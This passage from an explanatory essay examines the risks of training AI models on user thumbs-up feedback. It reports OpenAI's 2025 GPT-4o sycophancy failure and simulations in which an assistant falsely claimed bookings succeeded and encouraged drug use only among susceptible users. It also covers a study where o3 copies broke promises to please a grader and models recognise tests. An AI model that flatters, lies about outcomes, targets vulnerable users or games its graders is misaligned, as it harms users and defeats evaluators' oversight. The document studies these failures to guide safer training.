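Other training goals are supposed to prevent this. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how they failed in an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. The company trains its models with several rewards at once, including rewards for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. For this update, it added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. It also changed the use of memory and the freshness of the data, among other things.

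The update began reaching users on Thursday 24 April 2025 and reached everyone the next day. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it told people what pleased them at the expense of what was true or good for them. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday the company could see something was wrong. It edited the model's shared instructions late that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

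Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that the thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback probably added to the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

Suppose, for example, that the main reward scores a frank answer 1 point higher than a flattering one, and that two changes each add 0.6 points to the flattering answer. With either change alone, the frank answer still scores 0.4 points higher, so engineers who test the changes separately find nothing wrong. With both changes, the flattering answer scores 0.2 points higher.

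OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report testing the same update without the thumbs reward. The case is therefore strong evidence that users can approve of a worse model, but weaker evidence that training on thumbs feedback made it worse.

Meta's experiment isolates the cause better, because its three versions differed only in the weight on hearts. Helpfulness fell even though its weight stayed at 0.7 and safety's at 0.3. Meta trained on all three goals together with limited computation, so a weight of 0.3 on hearts made up 23 per cent of the total (0.3/1.3) and reduced the influence of the other two goals.

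### Good results and an uneasy feeling

OpenAI tested the update before releasing it. Offline evaluations covered mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, and the results were generally good. Safety evaluations dealt mainly with malicious users. In a small A/B test, the company compared thumbs ratings, usage and people's choices between answers, and users seemed to like the new version.

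The A/B test measured users' approval correctly, but training had also rewarded approval, so a model that had learned to please people was bound to do well. The test therefore couldn't serve as an independent check on the training.

People who tried the model by hand came closer to finding the fault. Some expert testers said that it "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. None of them had been explicitly asked to check for sycophancy, and the release process had no evaluation for it, although OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discouraged it and some of its researchers were studying related problems. OpenAI chose to go by the users' approval rather than the testers' unease, and later called this "the wrong call".

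The company promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, to try some models on volunteers first, and to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

Some of this appears in OpenAI's later system cards, which report a model's safety tests. The *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) gave sycophancy scores for conversations like those on ChatGPT, where lower is better. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's main model scored 0.052. OpenAI had also used sycophancy scores as a training reward, so this offline improvement might partly reflect reward hacking. Better evidence comes from a random sample of live answers in early A/B tests, where sycophantic answers were 69 per cent less common for free users and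 75 per cent less common for paying users. If the same grader assessed the offline and live answers, though, its mistakes would affect both results.

OpenAI continued to train on user approval. The same card describes a router that chooses which model handles each request, a task similar to recommendation. The router learns partly from which answers users prefer and when they switch models, and partly from measured correctness.

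Later cards report tests for related harms. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced an evaluation set for emotional reliance on the assistant. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports tests for it in long conversations with simulated users, and OpenAI also looked for harmful answers during live experiments. The August 2026 card for ChatGPT's new default models, *GPT-5.6*, has no section on sycophancy, though OpenAI may still test for it without publishing the result. In October 2026, the Hungarian technology site PCWPlus reported in *Egy korszak véget ér* that OpenAI was putting more emphasis on getting ChatGPT to contradict users when they are wrong.

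The August card also reports a conflict between tests. In simulated conversations about self-harm, 90.1 per cent of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers complied with OpenAI's policies, down from 96.7 per cent for the previous model, a statistically significant drop. Live experiments showed no increase in undesirable answers. OpenAI released the model and said it would investigate the disagreement. This decision differs from the one in April 2025 because the live check looked for bad answers instead of counting approval, and OpenAI had deliberately made the simulated conversations difficult. But it shows that a significant loss on a test of behaviour doesn't automatically block a release.

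OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment evaluations that can block a model from being used inside the company. OpenAI introduced them because of the model's hacking abilities, so we can learn little about sycophancy from them. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a tester's unease has stopped a release since 2025, because system cards describe models that OpenAI did release.

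One test for sycophancy doesn't cover every form of it. The public benchmark syco-bench has four tests, which measure whether a model sides with the user against a friend, shifts its position to match the user's, favours an idea because it is the user's, and plays along with delusions. A model's results on one test are generally a weak guide to its results on another. The briefing would likewise need separate test cases for choosing articles that flatter a reader's opinions and for softening bad news in an explanation.

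Negative feedback is safer as a source of tests than as a reward. OpenAI tests new models on a set of past conversations in which users flagged a factual error. A separate grader with web access checks the new answers for errors. GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60 per cent fewer errors on this set than GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI used the flags to choose the questions, not to decide which answers were right, so a model couldn't raise its score by being agreeable.

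### Readers whom the average hides

Training on approval could also harm a few people while serving everybody else well. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in simulation in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. Their main model, Llama 3 8B, is small and long outdated. They had it talk to simulated users, trained it with KTO on the users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and repeated the cycle.

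In one setting, the assistant tried to book something, such as a flight, and the booking tool returned an error. The simulated users couldn't see the error and tended to react badly when told about it, so the assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another setting, modelled on therapy, users wanted support for something harmful, such as taking drugs, and approved when they got it, so the assistant learned to encourage them. The assistant had begun as a model with safety training, but the harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

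The researchers then changed the therapy setting so that only 2 per cent of users approved of such encouragement. The assistant learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and encouraged only them, while giving the others appropriate advice. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, it scored the same as before training.

Williams and colleagues also tested whether adding safety data to the training would keep the model's behaviour from getting worse. Even when safety data made up 75 per cent of the training data, it did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting. It did improve the model's scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests, so a team relying on those tests would have believed that the safety data had worked.

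Language models played all the users, which is the obvious objection to these experiments. The descriptions of susceptible users also hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, which made them easy to identify, although the targeting still appeared when the researchers removed the hint. The researchers acknowledge that they ran no experiments on real people, and cite a study from the same period by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback taught models to convince people that wrong answers were right. Meta's live test later found a much milder conflict between approval and helpfulness among real users, but it did not examine whether vulnerable people fared worse, so it isn't a replication.

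The experiment matters for recommenders because the briefing's model also reads a description of each person. Williams and colleagues note that developers have long trained recommenders in the same kind of loop. Suppose 2 per cent of readers give a thumbs-up to any story that promises easy money from betting. A model trained on everyone's feedback could fill those readers' briefings with such stories without changing anyone else's, and overall approval would rise. A random panel of 100 readers would include two such readers on average, with a 13 per cent chance of including none. The engineers would have to write test cases for them, for instance using the profile of someone who has asked for a pause on betting. No one has shown that a deployed recommender learned to do this from thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, but a test of average quality would be unlikely to reveal it.

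### Learning to please the grader

Sycophancy may be one form of a model's more general habit of doing whatever it expects its grader to reward. This habit is hard to detect because a model that follows its grader behaves exactly like one that follows its users as long as grader and users agree. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two behaviors in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what a model believed about its grader.

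Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI took copies of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in a training run meant to improve its abilities, with no safety training. They trained each copy further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One version implied that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. The other reversed the two preferences. The model was then given a coding task in which it had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and finishing the work.

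| Copy of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Late in training, the model's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. A similar trend appeared on average across 14 coding evaluations of harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. The model increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leaders and a fictional European law, while its preferences among those three changed comparatively little. Højmark and colleagues also tested an open model that had learned to cheat on tests. Beliefs about the grader shifted its behaviour by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

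This careful experiment is evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model to follow its grader. It is only indirect evidence about thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, because it used an automated code grader and copies of o3 without the safety training that a released model gets. It didn't test whether a model trained on users' feedback would treat users as the grader and please them in the same way, though one might expect that.

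The result bears more directly on evaluation, because a model that follows its grader may do well on any test it recognises as a test. The researchers taught the beliefs through documents partly because capable models can recognise a grader's preference in a prompt as a trap, and they give examples. The briefing's engineers can take the simpler precaution of making stored cases look exactly like ordinary mornings, with no wording that reveals the test. This matters most if they rent the language model, since they then get whatever habits its developer's training produced.

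### Four ways to use approval more safely

A team that wants to keep learning from thumbs could cap their weight, which would limit the damage without preventing it. Meta's experiment is the best evidence for this. With a weight of 0.1 instead of 0.3, helpfulness fell by 0.07 points instead of 0.25, and the researchers saw no repeated goodbyes. But the share of messages with "bye" still nearly tripled, and follow-up questions still fell by half. The benefit was also uncertain, since the 95 per cent confidence interval for the gain in hearts ran from about 1 to 19 per cent. The team can't find the right cap from approval alone, because a higher weight brought more approval in Meta's test.

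Another remedy is to count approval only when an output is good enough by some other measure. Suppose the briefing's model writes three possible lines for the card about the cancelled flight, and the engineers score each for accuracy and predicted approval.

| Line on the card | Accuracy | Predicted approval | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Your airline has cancelled the 18.40 flight" | 0.90 | 0.20 | 1.10 |
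| "Sorry, your airline has cancelled the 18.40 flight" | 0.90 | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| "Great news for your travel plans!" | 0.30 | 0.95 | 1.25 |

If training rewards the sum of approval and accuracy, the misleading line wins because its high approval makes up for its low accuracy. The sympathetic line wins if training first requires an accuracy of at least 0.7. Han and colleagues propose a similar rule for the goodbyes, counting hearts only when the helpfulness score is high, but they haven't tested it.

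The nearest test is a simulation in which Williams and colleagues had a language model veto harmful conversations before they could enter the training data as good examples. This often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version they tried worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, the assistant stopped lying about successful bookings and began to talk people out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. This harm was harder for the veto model to detect. A quality threshold depends on its grader, and training tends to reinforce the faults that the grader misses. This problem is smaller for a card's accuracy, which a grader can check against the article, than for advice.

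Asking people again later would help when they learn something after pressing the button. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the update, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. The briefing could show each reader a few of the week's cards on Sunday, chosen at random, and ask whether she was glad to have seen them. By then she may know that the transfer rumour was false. If readers were still glad to have seen 90 per cent of the transport stories they had given a thumbs-up, but only 60 per cent of the rumours, the engineers could train the preference model to predict the Sunday answers.

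The evidence for this is thin. Meta found a link between hearts and continued use, which suggests that quick reactions hold some information about later behaviour, but Han and colleagues warn that very long-term signals such as retention are much harder to predict from individual answers. Questions asked later also have response bias, because readers who have cancelled their subscriptions won't answer. Readers also can't report a harm they never discover, such as a month of articles chosen to agree with them.

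The last remedy is to let a tester's doubts hold up a release even when the numbers are good. The evidence is a single well-documented case, in which some of OpenAI's testers were right and the A/B test was misleading. One case can't show how often testers have doubts about an update that turns out to be fine. Suppose one update in twenty is bad, and testers feel uneasy about three-quarters of the bad ones and a fifth of the good ones. Then

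0.05 × 0.75 / (0.05 × 0.75 + 0.95 × 0.20) = 0.16,

so only about one in six of the updates that worry them is bad. If their doubts vetoed a release outright, the team would throw away five good updates for each bad one it stopped.

A temporary hold has a much smaller downside. The engineers can spend a few days turning "it feels off" into named faults and counting them in both versions, then release the update if they find nothing. Like the briefing's other release rules, the rule for holding an update has to be set before anyone sees the A/B test results. In April 2025, OpenAI had to decide on an update when it already knew that users approved of it and the only evidence against it was a feeling that something was off.
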